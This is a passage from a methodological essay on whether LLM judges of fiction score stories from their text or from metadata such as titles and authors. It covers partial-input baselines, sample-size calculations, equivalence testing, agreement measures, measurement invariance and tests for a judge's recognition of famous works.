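These controls would help explain why the 20 machine-written stories got similarly low average scores in both modes. Wang and Zhou write that these stories' identifiers "carry no literary signal". If the identifiers gave the judge no information, it must have relied on its category prior, and a blank identifier should get about the same low score. If a blank identifier gets 3.5 instead, something in the identifiers, perhaps the name of a model, lowered the scores. Uninformative identifiers would also leave all 20 stories tied in metadata-only mode,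 apart from noise, whatever their ratings.

### Getting the answer without the evidence

Metadata-only mode resembles the partial-input baseline, an older test in language research. In that test, researchers remove part of the input that a task supposedly requires and measure how well a model does without it.

The best-known cases come from natural language inference. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, paid workers read a picture caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) quotes a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. For "neither", the worker wrote that she was selling them to help provide for her family. If workers often write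 "neither" hypotheses by adding a motive, a model can learn that pattern and answer without using the caption.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a model on the hypotheses alone in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). The model got 69.0% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer, and it beat that baseline on six of ten datasets. Hypotheses written by language models also contain clues to the correct label, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). Machine-written stories may likewise share patterns, which a judge could use to categorise them without assessing each one.

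*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) found the same weakness in question answering. In a test based on children's books, a model had to fill in a missing word after reading 20 sentences. For three of the four types of word, it did about as well with only the last sentence. But on a dataset of CNN news stories, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6% without the passage. That dataset replaces all names with placeholders, and Kaushik and Lipton suggest that this stopped models from relying on what they had learned about particular people. Their result is a reason to add a partial-text condition for story judges, with only the opening paragraph. If that gives the same scores as the full text, the judge may not be using the rest.

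When a model fails on partial input, the dataset may still contain shortcuts that use the full input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset in which each answer depended on a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. A model given only one of the sentences could not beat chance, but a model given both could get every answer right without understanding either. They then found a milder version of this problem in SNLI. When they added just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, and the model solved 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the premise. For example, given the word "camera" and the sentence "The young boy is crying", it correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling.

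Similarly, a large difference between C and M doesn't prove that the judge assessed the story. It may have scored the text by its length, or by the combination of a title and a first line. The comparison is also of little use unless the full-input score is good. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved only 2 of 85 visual puzzles without the images, but it did no better with them at the same reasoning setting.

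*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) describes models that could often answer without the premise but still used it when the researchers edited it to change the answer. So if M matches C, the judge could have produced its scores without the text, but it may have used the text anyway.

Poliak and colleagues trained their baseline on the partial input, so its success revealed patterns in the dataset. A prompted judge that scores a story from its title has had no such training, and its success depends on what it already knows about the work. Changing the texts can therefore reveal more about the judge than adding similar ones.

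### How many runs and how many texts

Because scores vary between runs, the researcher needs enough of them to tell a mode effect from noise. The standard formula is

N = kσ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

N is the number of scores in each condition, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Δ the smallest difference worth detecting. z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and z₂ is 1.28 for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The factor k is the sum of the squared weights that the comparison gives to the condition averages. C − M has the weights 1 and −1, so k = 1² + (−1)² = 2.

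Popov planned his study with σ = 0.536, from a pilot, and Δ = 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 10. For k = 2 this gives

N = 2 × 0.287 × 10.51 / 0.01 ≈ 604

That is 151 runs per document per condition when split across four documents, and Popov used 152. Averaging over conditions lowers k, so fewer runs are needed. For example, comparing the average of three labels with the average of two gives k = 3 × (1/3)² + 2 × (1/2)² = 0.83, and 63 runs per document per condition are enough. Testing whether the text adds as much when the judge knows the title, (B − M) − (C − N), raises k to 4 because it combines four averages with weights of 1 or −1, so 302 runs per document per condition are needed. Halving Δ quadruples the required number of runs in each case.

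The pilot should use the same judge, rubric and scale as the main study. Popov's pilot used a different model, and the three judges in his main study were much less noisy, so fewer runs would have been enough.

The formula covers only the noise between runs. It says how precisely a study measures the average mode effect on these four documents, but a researcher usually wants to know about texts of that kind in general, and the effect may differ from one text to the next. Let τ be the standard deviation of the mode effect between texts. With n texts and r runs of each text in each mode, the variance of the average difference is

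τ²/n + 2σ²/(nr)

More runs per text shrink only the second term. If τ is 0.3, four texts with 152 runs each give a standard error of 0.15, while 100 texts with six runs each give 0.04 from almost the same number of scores. The next table shows how many texts are needed to detect an average difference of 0.1 with the same 90% chance.

| Runs per text in each mode | Texts needed | Scores in each mode |
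|---|---|---|
| 1 | 699 | 699 |
| 3 | 296 | 888 |
| 6 | 196 | 1,176 |
| 12 | 145 | 1,740 |
| 152 | 99 | 15,048 |

With τ = 0.3, a study needs at least 95 texts, however many runs it uses. After finding that label effects varied between documents, Popov switched to 90 texts and 12 runs in his second study.

Related texts provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Popov's 90 texts came from 30 writing assignments, each completed by three models, and his main tests treated the assignments as the independent units. Ten stories by Chekhov all share his reputation, so in metadata-only mode they are closer to one observation than to ten.

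One run per text needs the fewest scores in total, but a study of item-level agreement needs several, because it has to separate each text's own mode effect from noise. Several runs on a few hundred texts are affordable. Popov's second study collected 25,920 scores for less than $50, although full-length stories would cost more to process than his texts. Finding 200 suitable texts with quality ratings that don't depend on fame will probably take far more effort than scoring them.

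## Measuring whether the scores agree

For each text i, let D_i = C_i − M_i be the difference between its content-only and metadata-only scores. Many measures can summarise these differences, and two modes can agree perfectly on one and not at all on another.

Suppose a judge scores six stories 2.0, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 from their texts, and 4.5, 4.0, 3.5, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, in the same order, from their titles. Both sets of scores average 3.25, so the mean difference is 0 and a paired t-test gives p = 1. But the correlation between the modes is −1 and the ranking is reversed, so an editor who bought the three highest-scoring stories would buy none of the same stories in the two modes.

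### Testing the averages

The mean difference, D̄, estimates the average mode effect. A paired t-test divides it by its standard error,

t = D̄ / (s/√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of texts. The test concerns only the weakest claim, equal averages, and it is poor evidence even for that, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real difference. Lakens (2017) warns that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect.

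The usual remedy is a pair of one-sided tests, known as TOST. The researcher fixes the equivalence margin δ in advance and tries to reject two hypotheses, that the true difference is −δ or lower and that it is +δ or higher:

t₁ = (D̄ + δ) / (s/√n)

t₂ = (D̄ − δ) / (s/√n)

If t₁ is high enough and t₂ is low enough to be significant at the 5% level, the averages are equivalent within δ. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side.

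A difference that probably exists can still count as equivalent to zero in this sense. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25. The 90% interval for the difference ran from +0.002 to +0.229, so one system was probably slightly better, but by less than the researchers had decided would matter.

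The result depends on the margin, which researchers choose in different ways. A common rule of thumb is to use half the standard deviation of the ratings, which would have given the audio study a looser margin of 0.44. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used 0.30 on a five-point scale. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which tests whether a model can replace a human annotator, sets the margin at a fraction of the variation among human annotators. For story scores, the best guide is the smallest gap that someone will act on. If a publisher wants to tell canonical from pulp fiction, which differ by 0.13 on SAGE's cultural layer, a margin of 0.25 is too wide.

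A researcher who has already seen the data can't choose a margin fairly, but can still report the smallest margin the results would have met. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls these margins exclusion bounds. They rule out effects larger than the bound without implying that smaller effects are negligible.

Even with a well-chosen margin, TOST compares only the averages. With the six stories above, the 90% interval is ±1.54, so TOST would not find equivalence at any sensible margin, but only because there are so few stories. With 600 stories in the same pattern, a hundred at each score, the interval shrinks to ±0.11. TOST would then find the averages equivalent within 0.2, even though the correlation would still be −1.

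*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example with human judges. Professional translators scored Korean translations out of 100, seeing each passage either alone or within its document. The average scores differed by 0.07 points (90% interval −0.83 to +0.97), well within the margin of 3. Yet a document's score from isolated passages explained only 20% of the variance in its score when the translators saw the whole document. Comparing the averages alone would not have revealed this gap, though some of it is noise, since the translators often disagreed with one another.

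The same experiment shows that scores can be equivalent because the scoring method misses a difference. Documents assembled from passages by different translation systems, so that style and terminology kept changing, got about the same scores as coherent documents. Yet when other raters saw matched pairs and were asked which version was by a single translator, they chose the coherent one 87.3% of the time. People could perceive the inconsistency, but the scoring form had no place to record it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a valid judge's verdict to stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and to change when a small edit alters that quality. A study of input modes can test the second requirement by including damaged versions of some stories, which should score lower in content-only mode.

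### Agreement on each text

Medical researchers faced the item-level question when they wanted to replace one instrument with another. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, compared a large and a small meter that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The two meters' readings from 17 people correlated at 0.94, and the average difference was only 2.1 litres per minute. But for an individual, the small meter could read about 80 litres per minute below the large one or 76 above it, too much for clinical use.

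Bland and Altman calculated that range, which they call the limits of agreement, from the mean and standard deviation of the differences. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them should fall within it. The table lists the limits of agreement and the other common measures for pairs of scores.

| Measure | Formula | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of agreement | D̄ ± 1.96s | Item-level agreement, in points on the scale |
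| Intraclass correlation | (B − W) / (B + W) | Item-level agreement, relative to how much the texts differ |
| Concordance correlation | 2s_CM / (s_C² + s_M² + D̄²) | Item-level agreement, relative to how much the texts differ |
| Pearson correlation | s_CM / (s_C s_M) | Whether the scores lie on a straight line, whatever its slope or height |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | Same ranking |
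| Kendall correlation | (pairs of texts in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | Same ranking |
| Share of changed decisions | Texts that cross a cut-off between modes / n | Item-level agreement for one decision |

Here s_C and s_M are the standard deviations of the scores in each mode, and s_CM is their covariance. This is the simplest of several versions of the intraclass correlation. B is twice the variance of the texts' average scores over the two modes, and W is half the average squared difference between a text's two scores. If every text's two scores are identical, W is 0 and the coefficient is 1.

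The next table shows these measures for the six stories. The content-only scores range from 2.0 to 4.5 in every case. The metadata-only scores are reversed in the first case, all 0.5 higher in the second, and half as far from the average in the third.

| Measure | Reversed | Raised by 0.5 | Squeezed by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Limits of agreement | −3.7 to +3.7 | −0.5 to −0.5 | −0.9 to +0.9 |
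| Intraclass correlation | −1 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Concordance correlation | −1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed decisions, cut-off 3.5 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

The mean difference does not detect the reversed or squeezed scores, and the rank correlations do not detect the raised or squeezed ones. Squeezing is plausible in metadata-only mode, where the judge may rely on its prior for the category. A researcher can detect it by plotting each story's difference (text score minus metadata score) against the average of its two scores, as Bland and Altman recommend. If the metadata scores are squeezed, the difference will be negative for weak stories and positive for good ones.

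Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect correlation, but it can change decisions based on the scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve language models gave 977 Portuguese school essays marks out of 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but on average the most lenient model marked 30 points above the humans and the harshest 189 below. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh model reversed 57% of the pass-or-fail decisions. It still reversed 26% after its marks were corrected for average harshness using 100 essays marked by humans.

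Correlation also depends on which texts are in the sample. The breath meters correlated at 0.94 over all 17 people, but at 0.88 among those with low readings and 0.90 among those with high ones. The correlations were lower within each half because the people in it differed less, although the meters agreed no less closely. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, found the same problem in automatic measures of whether a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning. Several measures correlated reasonably well with human ratings on existing datasets, but many of them showed no correlation on a new test set where large changes of style didn't go together with changes of meaning.

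The intraclass and concordance correlations have the same weakness, since both measure disagreement relative to how much the texts differ. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against crediting a judge for a high reliability coefficient that comes partly from the texts it scored. In a corpus of masterpieces and machine-written exercises, almost any two sets of scores will correlate. A researcher should therefore also report the limits of agreement and calculate the correlations within each group of texts.

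To test whether C_i and M_i are equally accurate, the researcher compares each with the expert ratings E_i and checks whether their errors are similar in size.

### How closely a mode agrees with itself

Scores from two modes can't be expected to agree more closely than scores from repeated runs within each mode, a limit often called the noise ceiling. A typical difference of 0.3 points between modes is strong evidence of a mode effect if two content-only runs on the same story typically differ by 0.05, but no evidence of one if they typically differ by 0.3.

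With two runs in each mode, the researcher can separate the mode effect from the noise. Let s_D be the standard deviation of the differences between the modes, after averaging the two runs in each. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the differences between the two runs in each mode. The mode effect then varies between texts with variance

τ² = s_D² − (s₁² + s₂²)/4

Bland and Altman's meters are a good example because each person blew into each meter twice. The figures are s_D = 33.2, s₁ = 21.6 and s₂ = 28.2, so τ is about 28 litres per minute. The two meters' readings for the same person differed by more than their own noise can explain, although their averages were almost identical.

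The correlation between the two modes can be expected to be no higher than the square root of the product of their run-to-run correlations. If content-only runs correlate at 0.80 and metadata-only runs at 0.95, that limit is about 0.87, so a correlation of 0.85 between the modes is nearly perfect agreement. If both run-to-run correlations are 0.99, the same 0.85 indicates that the modes consistently score some texts differently.

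Sunkavalli's essays show how far agreement between two sets of scores can fall below the ceiling. Each model marked every essay three times, so the variance of the marks can be split into parts.

| Source of variation | Variance (points²) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays and their topics | 14,552 | 60% |
| Harshness of the model | 4,048 | 17% |
| Different opinions of particular essays or topics | 3,716 | 15% |
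| Repeated runs | 1,877 | 8% |

From these figures, two runs of the same model should correlate at about 0.91, and runs of two different models at about 0.72. The second figure falls to 0.60 if differences in harshness count as disagreement. A similar table for input modes would have one row for the average mode effect and another for mode effects on particular texts.

A judge may also give consistent scores for reasons unrelated to its competence. Sunkavalli ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Lowering it to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. At 0, a judge may repeat its scores exactly, so the ceiling can be perfect and any difference between modes counts as a mode effect, however trivial its cause. Consistency also did not make the marks accurate. Two trained people marked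 each of four sets of English essays, and the best model came closer to the human marks than the two people came to each other on only one set.

Changing the input mode also changes the prompt, so a reworded prompt is often a fairer baseline than an identical one. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for testing rubrics, measures both baselines. It counts how often a judge changes its choice between two answers when it repeats the comparison, and it correlates scores under the original rubric with scores under paraphrases. Rewording can have a large effect. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubrics, the models' order from harshest to most lenient stayed almost the same in Portuguese (a Kendall correlation of 0.89) but changed much more in English (0.56).

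The baseline doesn't need to cover every text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared judging a whole rubric at once with judging one criterion at a time. It reran the whole-rubric judges on a random 10% of its cases to measure their run-to-run variation. When comparing input modes, the repeated sample should include texts from every group, because a judge's scores may vary much more between runs for an unknown title than for one of Kafka's.

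### What SAGE's published figures leave open

SAGE has no noise ceiling because there were no repeated runs, and Wang and Zhou don't report the correlation between the modes. But the published averages and standard deviations limit what that correlation could be.

On the cultural layer, the gaps between the averages for canonical, pulp and machine-written stories contribute 0.300 to the overall variance, and the spread within these categories contributes 0.200. The total is 0.500, so the overall standard deviation is about 0.71.

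A hypothetical judge recognises only a story's category. In each mode it returns the category average plus random noise, drawn independently each time and large enough to produce the published spread. Its scores in the two modes would have zero correlation within each category, but over all 100 stories they would correlate at 0.300/0.500, or 0.60. In many studies that would pass for moderate agreement.

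In this scenario, the difference between a story's two scores has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.200), or about 0.63. The average difference over 100 stories has a standard error of 0.063. Metadata-only scores were 0.02 higher on this layer, so the 90% interval would run from about −0.09 to +0.13. The averages would pass TOST for equivalence with a margin of 0.2, but the two scores for an individual story could still differ by about 1.2 points in either direction, almost as much as the average gap between canonical and machine-written stories.

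This scenario is hypothetical, and SAGE's modes may agree much better than they do here. The next table keeps the published averages and spreads and varies only how strongly the modes correlate within each category.

| Correlation within categories | Correlation over all stories | 90% interval for the average difference | 95% range for single stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.09 to +0.13 | ±1.2 |
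| 0.5 | 0.80 | −0.05 to +0.09 | ±0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | −0.01 to +0.05 | ±0.4 |

Every row fits the published cultural averages and the non-significant t-test. Wang and Zhou's public files should show which is closest to the truth.

The number of changed decisions would depend on the cut-off. In the category-only scenario, if scores are normally distributed, about 38% of the stories would cross a cut-off of 4.0, where the rubric's "strong" band begins. Only about 9% would cross a cut-off of 3.0, because most human stories are well above it in both modes.

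On the emotional layer, the figures show that the two modes did not agree closely on every story. Metadata-only scores averaged 0.05 lower, and the paired t-test was not significant. With 100 stories, a difference of 0.05 is non-significant only if the standard deviation of the differences is above about 0.25, or 0.23 if the 0.05 was rounded up. The 95% range for single stories is therefore at least about ±0.45 around the average difference. So the non-significant result that Wang and Zhou cite as evidence of mode invariance implies that some stories' scores differed between modes by nearly half a point or more. Noise between runs may account for much of this, but nobody can tell how much without repeated runs.

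Wang and Zhou's argument against reputation depends on the non-significant result for the 20 machine-written stories, which is also weaker than it seems. These stories' cultural scores have a standard deviation of 0.62. If the modes don't correlate within this category, the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.62 × √2, or 0.88, and the average difference has a standard error of 0.20. The average difference must then exceed 0.41 to be significant, so the test could miss it if the judge scored machine-written stories 0.4 points higher from their titles than from their texts. The observed difference was at most 0.09, but its 90% interval could still extend from −0.25 to +0.43, which is too wide to show that the identifiers had no effect.

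A larger study could settle the question of averages. To have a 90% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero, TOST needs about

n = 10.8s² / δ²

texts. With s = 0.63 and a margin of 0.1, that is roughly 430 stories, compared with about 110 for a margin of 0.2.

### Whether the dimensions keep their meaning

A judge that scores stories on several dimensions can produce matching overall scores by forming one general impression of each story and repeating it for every dimension. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to detect this, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which shows the correlations between several traits, each measured by several methods. For example, people's shyness scores on a questionnaire should correlate with their friends' ratings of their shyness, and more strongly than with their honesty scores on the same questionnaire.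 If the two questionnaire scores correlate more strongly with each other, they may reflect how people answer questionnaires more than their personalities.

For SAGE, the layers are the traits and the input modes are the methods. Three layers in two modes give six sets of scores and 15 pairwise correlations.

| Kind of correlation | Number | Values in the category-only scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer, different modes | 3 | 0.60 (cultural), 0.41 (emotional), 0.45 (existential) |
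| Different layers, same mode | 6 | 0.65 to 0.68 (published, with the modes pooled) |
| Different layers, different modes | 6 | 0.43 to 0.52 |

Campbell and Fiske would require the correlations in the top row to be clearly above zero and higher than those in the other two rows. The category-only scenario fails the second requirement, because stories' cultural scores from the text would correlate more strongly with their existential scores from the text than with their cultural scores from the title. Campbell and Fiske would also expect a similar pattern of correlations between layers whichever modes the scores come from. Wang and Zhou present their correlations between layers as evidence that the layers measure distinct qualities, but without the top row, those correlations can't show whether a layer measures the same quality in both modes.

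The correlations between layers also depend heavily on the mix of stories. The gaps between the three categories would produce correlations of 0.43 to 0.52 even if the layers were unrelated within each category. Pauli and colleagues found a similar dependence on the data when people rated rewritten sentences. The correlation between style change and meaning preservation was 0.71 in one dataset of simplified sentences and −0.34 in one where the rewriting changed the sentiment. Correlations in the matrix can be compared fairly only if they all come from the same texts, preferably within one category at a time.

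Correlations between dimensions also rise when a judge scores them together, because an overall impression influences each score, which education researchers call a halo. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation left between an essay's sub-scores after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved it, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. SAGE's judge scores the four dimensions of a layer in the same conversation, so in a matrix of all twelve dimensions, the halo would probably raise the correlations within each layer somewhat. Separate calls would reduce it, although an author's reputation could still raise every score in metadata-only mode.

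Such a matrix needs many texts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used one to compare a new questionnaire for language models with a standard personality test. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.75. Even with 100 stories, a correlation of 0.60 has an interval of 0.46 to 0.71, which is too wide to distinguish it reliably from 0.65.

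Correlations can all look right even if a score of 4 means something different in each mode. Psychologists test for this under the name of measurement invariance. They assume that the scores on several dimensions reflect an underlying quality, such as a story's emotional depth:

x = a + bη + e

Here x is the score on one dimension, η is the underlying quality, and e is whatever is specific to that score. The intercept a is the score at a reference level of quality, and the loading b is how much the score rises when quality rises by one unit. The researcher fits the model to both modes and then tests increasingly strict requirements.

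| Level | What must be the same in both modes | A failure in story scores |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which dimensions reflect which quality | From titles, all twelve dimensions reflect only the author's fame |
| Metric | The loadings, b | From titles, emotional granularity hardly changes with emotional depth, because critics seldom discuss it |
| Scalar | The loadings and the intercepts, a | From titles, interiority is 0.3 higher at the same emotional depth |

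If the metric level holds, a one-unit rise in quality has the same effect on the scores in both modes. Comparing the modes' averages as measures of quality also requires the scalar level. Otherwise, a gap of 0.3 between the averages could come from a shift in one dimension's intercept, and opposite shifts in two dimensions could cancel and leave the layer average unchanged. Because both modes score the same stories, the statistical model should also allow the parts of the scores specific to each dimension to correlate across modes.

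This definition is narrower than mode invariance as Wang and Zhou use the term. Measurement invariance concerns how the scores relate to the quality, so a judge could satisfy it and still perceive more emotional depth in every story when it sees the author's name. The Belgian crime survey's questions about the police were a similar case.

A related approach shows which dimensions of an individual text receive unpredictable scores. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied 1,600 news summaries rated by eight people and 17 language models. They fitted the same statistical model separately to the people's ratings and the language models' ratings, with terms for the quality of each summary, the harshness of each rater and the difficulty of scoring well on each dimension. They then measured how far the ratings were from the statistical model's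 predictions. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but the sizes of the deviations correlated at only 0.15. The language models' deviations were especially large on whether a summary was consistent with its source, and the people's on whether it was coherent. The same analysis could be applied to content-only and metadata-only scores, with several runs or several models as the raters. It could show, for example, that a judge's scores for cultural specificity are as stable from titles as from texts, but that its scores for psychological interiority are less stable from titles.

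## Finding out why the scores agree

A judge's content-only and metadata-only scores may agree for at least five reasons. The judge may assess quality correctly from both inputs. It may recognise the story from its text and score its reputation in both modes. It may give both inputs the score of a typical story of that kind. Its scores may vary so little that almost any two sets would agree. Or information may have leaked from one condition into the other. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different results in further tests.

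### Quality or recognition

The first two explanations are the hardest to separate, because both predict agreement on individual stories and not just on average. One way to separate them is to compare the content-only scores with blind expert ratings. If the judge assesses quality, its scores should match the ratings as closely on stories it doesn't recognise as on those it does, but if it relies on recognition, they should match less closely on the unrecognised stories. Checking whether the agreement between modes weakens for obscure stories wouldn't help, since M_i falls back on the category prior there under both explanations.

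Regression offers a second test, with blind expert ratings as E_i:

C_i = a + bE_i + gM_i + error

If reputation affects the content-only score, g is positive. But g can also be positive because the experts' ratings are imprecise and M_i reflects some real quality that the ratings missed. The researcher should therefore fit the equation twice, once to the original stories and once to versions with enough names changed that the judge no longer recognises them. If g is lower for the changed versions, recognition probably contributed to the original g.

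Conversely, a judge that has memorised a much-reprinted story may recall its scenes when it sees the title, and assess those. Both scores are then based on the text, so the metadata-only score is weak evidence of how the judge would rate a book it knows only from reviews.

### Recognition while scoring

In *What is Good?*, Birger Moëll looked for signs of recognition in the reasoning traces that the judge, DeepSeek R1, writes before it answers. The model received five texts from each of six levels: literary fiction, prestige journalism, news, blogs, social media and anonymous forums. It assigned each text to a level and scored it from 1 to 10.

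The model named the source in 6 of the 30 traces without being asked. Two of the six were prestige journalism, and the other four were literary texts. The sample had five literary texts, all openings of well-known novels. The four that the model named averaged 9.5, while the fifth, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, got 8. This gap is consistent with recognition inflating the scores, but one unrecognised text is far too few to establish that.

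Moëll also reports that the model assigned the right level to 4 of the 6 texts it recognised and to 20 of the other 24. This comparison is unreliable because the paper is inconsistent about which text was the sixth one recognised. One passage lists Gay Talese's profile of Frank Sinatra, while another lists Joan Didion's essay, which the model misclassified. If it was Talese's profile, and the model classified that correctly, the figures become 5 of 6 and 19 of 24, and the model no longer does worse on the texts it recognised.

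Six is probably a minimum, since a model can recognise a text without saying so. The traces don't fully show what affects the scores. For example, models often praise a text's precise vocabulary in their traces, but replacing that vocabulary with plainer words hardly lowered the scores.

To test familiarity more directly, Moëll wrote five imitations, each in the style of one of the literary authors but with new characters and settings. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. Recognition could explain the gap, but Moëll points out that the imitations are also worse writing, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. Unfamiliar stories by accomplished writers would make a better comparison. The imitations' averages ranged from 9.0 for Toni Morrison to 5.8 for Kazuo Ishiguro, which is some evidence that unknown texts don't all get the same score.

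In a second experiment, Moëll damaged passages from five famous novels in six ways and had the same model score every version.

| Damage | Average loss (points out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Plainer vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 |
| Rhythm flattened | 1.99 |
| Voice made generic | 2.34 |
| Sentence structure simplified | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

The originals scored 9 or 10, and the fully damaged versions scored between 2 and 5. A judge that scored any passage it recognised on reputation alone would not have produced this drop. The losses also differed between authors in a way that fits their prose. Making the voice generic lowered Virginia Woolf's score by 5.7 points and George Orwell's by 0.4.

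Still, damage can make a passage harder to recognise as well as worse. Morrison's *Beloved* opens with "124 was spiteful", where 124 is a house number. With plainer vocabulary this became "124 was mean", which is still easy to recognise, and the passage lost only 0.5 points. The fully damaged version began "The house was bad" and lost 6.4. Some of that loss could be because the judge no longer recognised a famous book. Applying the same damage to unfamiliar passages of similar quality would show whether this is so. If they lose as many points as the famous ones, the judge is responding to the writing.

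### How well models identify books and authors

A model may have memorised a famous text, and it may also know an author's style well enough to identify a text it has never seen. *OWL* (2025) tested memory by giving models passages from books and asking for the source or a missing character name. Accuracy was high for *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* but near zero for some less prominent books.

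*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify authors by style, using 206 stories and novel excerpts posted online in September and October 2026, too recently for the models to have trained on them. The models had no web access and no list of candidate authors. The most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.2, and its results depended heavily on the author's fame, measured by the number of ratings on Goodreads.

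| Author's Goodreads ratings | Stories whose author the model named |
|---|---|
| No profile | 4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 50% |
| More than 10,000 | 100% |

The model attributed a new story, "Lost Child", to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence, citing its clipped syntax and menacing subject matter. So removing the byline from a new story by a famous author doesn't make it unfamiliar to a judge this capable. Rewriting the text only partly solves this problem. When Desai and colleagues had another model paraphrase the texts to disguise their authors, accuracy fell in nearly all domains, but stories and scientific papers were the least affected.

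Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. Tests on short passages, such as Moëll's, may therefore understate how often a judge recognises a complete story.

These figures don't apply directly to GPT-5-mini, the SAGE judge, which is smaller and older. Models differ widely in this ability. On anonymous peer reviews for a machine learning conference, Fable 5.2 named 55% of the authors and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named 5%. But most of SAGE's canonical stories have been in print for decades, and GPT-5-mini may have trained on them. Desai and colleagues also asked for the author directly. A judge that can name an author when asked may not use that knowledge when it scores, so a recognition test identifies the stories whose scores recognition could have changed, but doesn't show that it changed them.

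*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, used a set of five memory tests to exclude stories its models already knew.

| Test | What the model receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The first 300 words | The name of the work |
| Missing name | A 50-word passage with one character's name hidden | The name |
| Continuation | 60 words from the story | The exact words that follow |
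| Ending | The title and a synopsis of the opening situation | The ending |
| Title | The title, author and place of publication | Whether it knows the story |

In a study of input modes, the first three tests detect recognition from the text, and the last two detect recall of the story from its metadata. Positive results need checking by hand. Every warning in *ANIMASK* was a false alarm, caused for example by character names that any model could guess or headings that recur throughout a script.

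Because models can also identify authors by style, the researcher should also ask "Who wrote this?" several times. When Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 attribute Reddit comments five times each, it was right every time for 25% of them, wrong every time for 63%, and right only in some runs for the other 12%. The test should also use the same reasoning setting as the judge. For accounts only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, raising the setting from low to maximum increased its accuracy from 8% to 38%.

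A quicker check is to give the model only an author's name and ask how familiar the author is. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, and of none of the 91 stories by authors it rated as unfamiliar. A researcher can use these ratings to sort stories before collecting scores. Recognition questions belong in separate sessions from scoring, because asking who wrote a story just before scoring it would make the judge more likely to consider the author's reputation.

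### Telling the judge to ignore what it knows

Wang and Zhou's content-only prompt forbids the use of prior knowledge. The best evidence on whether such a ban works comes from forecasting, where researchers want to test models on past events without letting them use what they know about the outcome. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from forecasting tournaments. The answers to 201 of these predated all the models' training cutoffs, and the answers to about 275 came after them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If this instruction had worked, the models should have forecast both groups about equally well.

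The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If the same holds for fiction, the instruction will work worst for the most famous stories, where recognition matters most.

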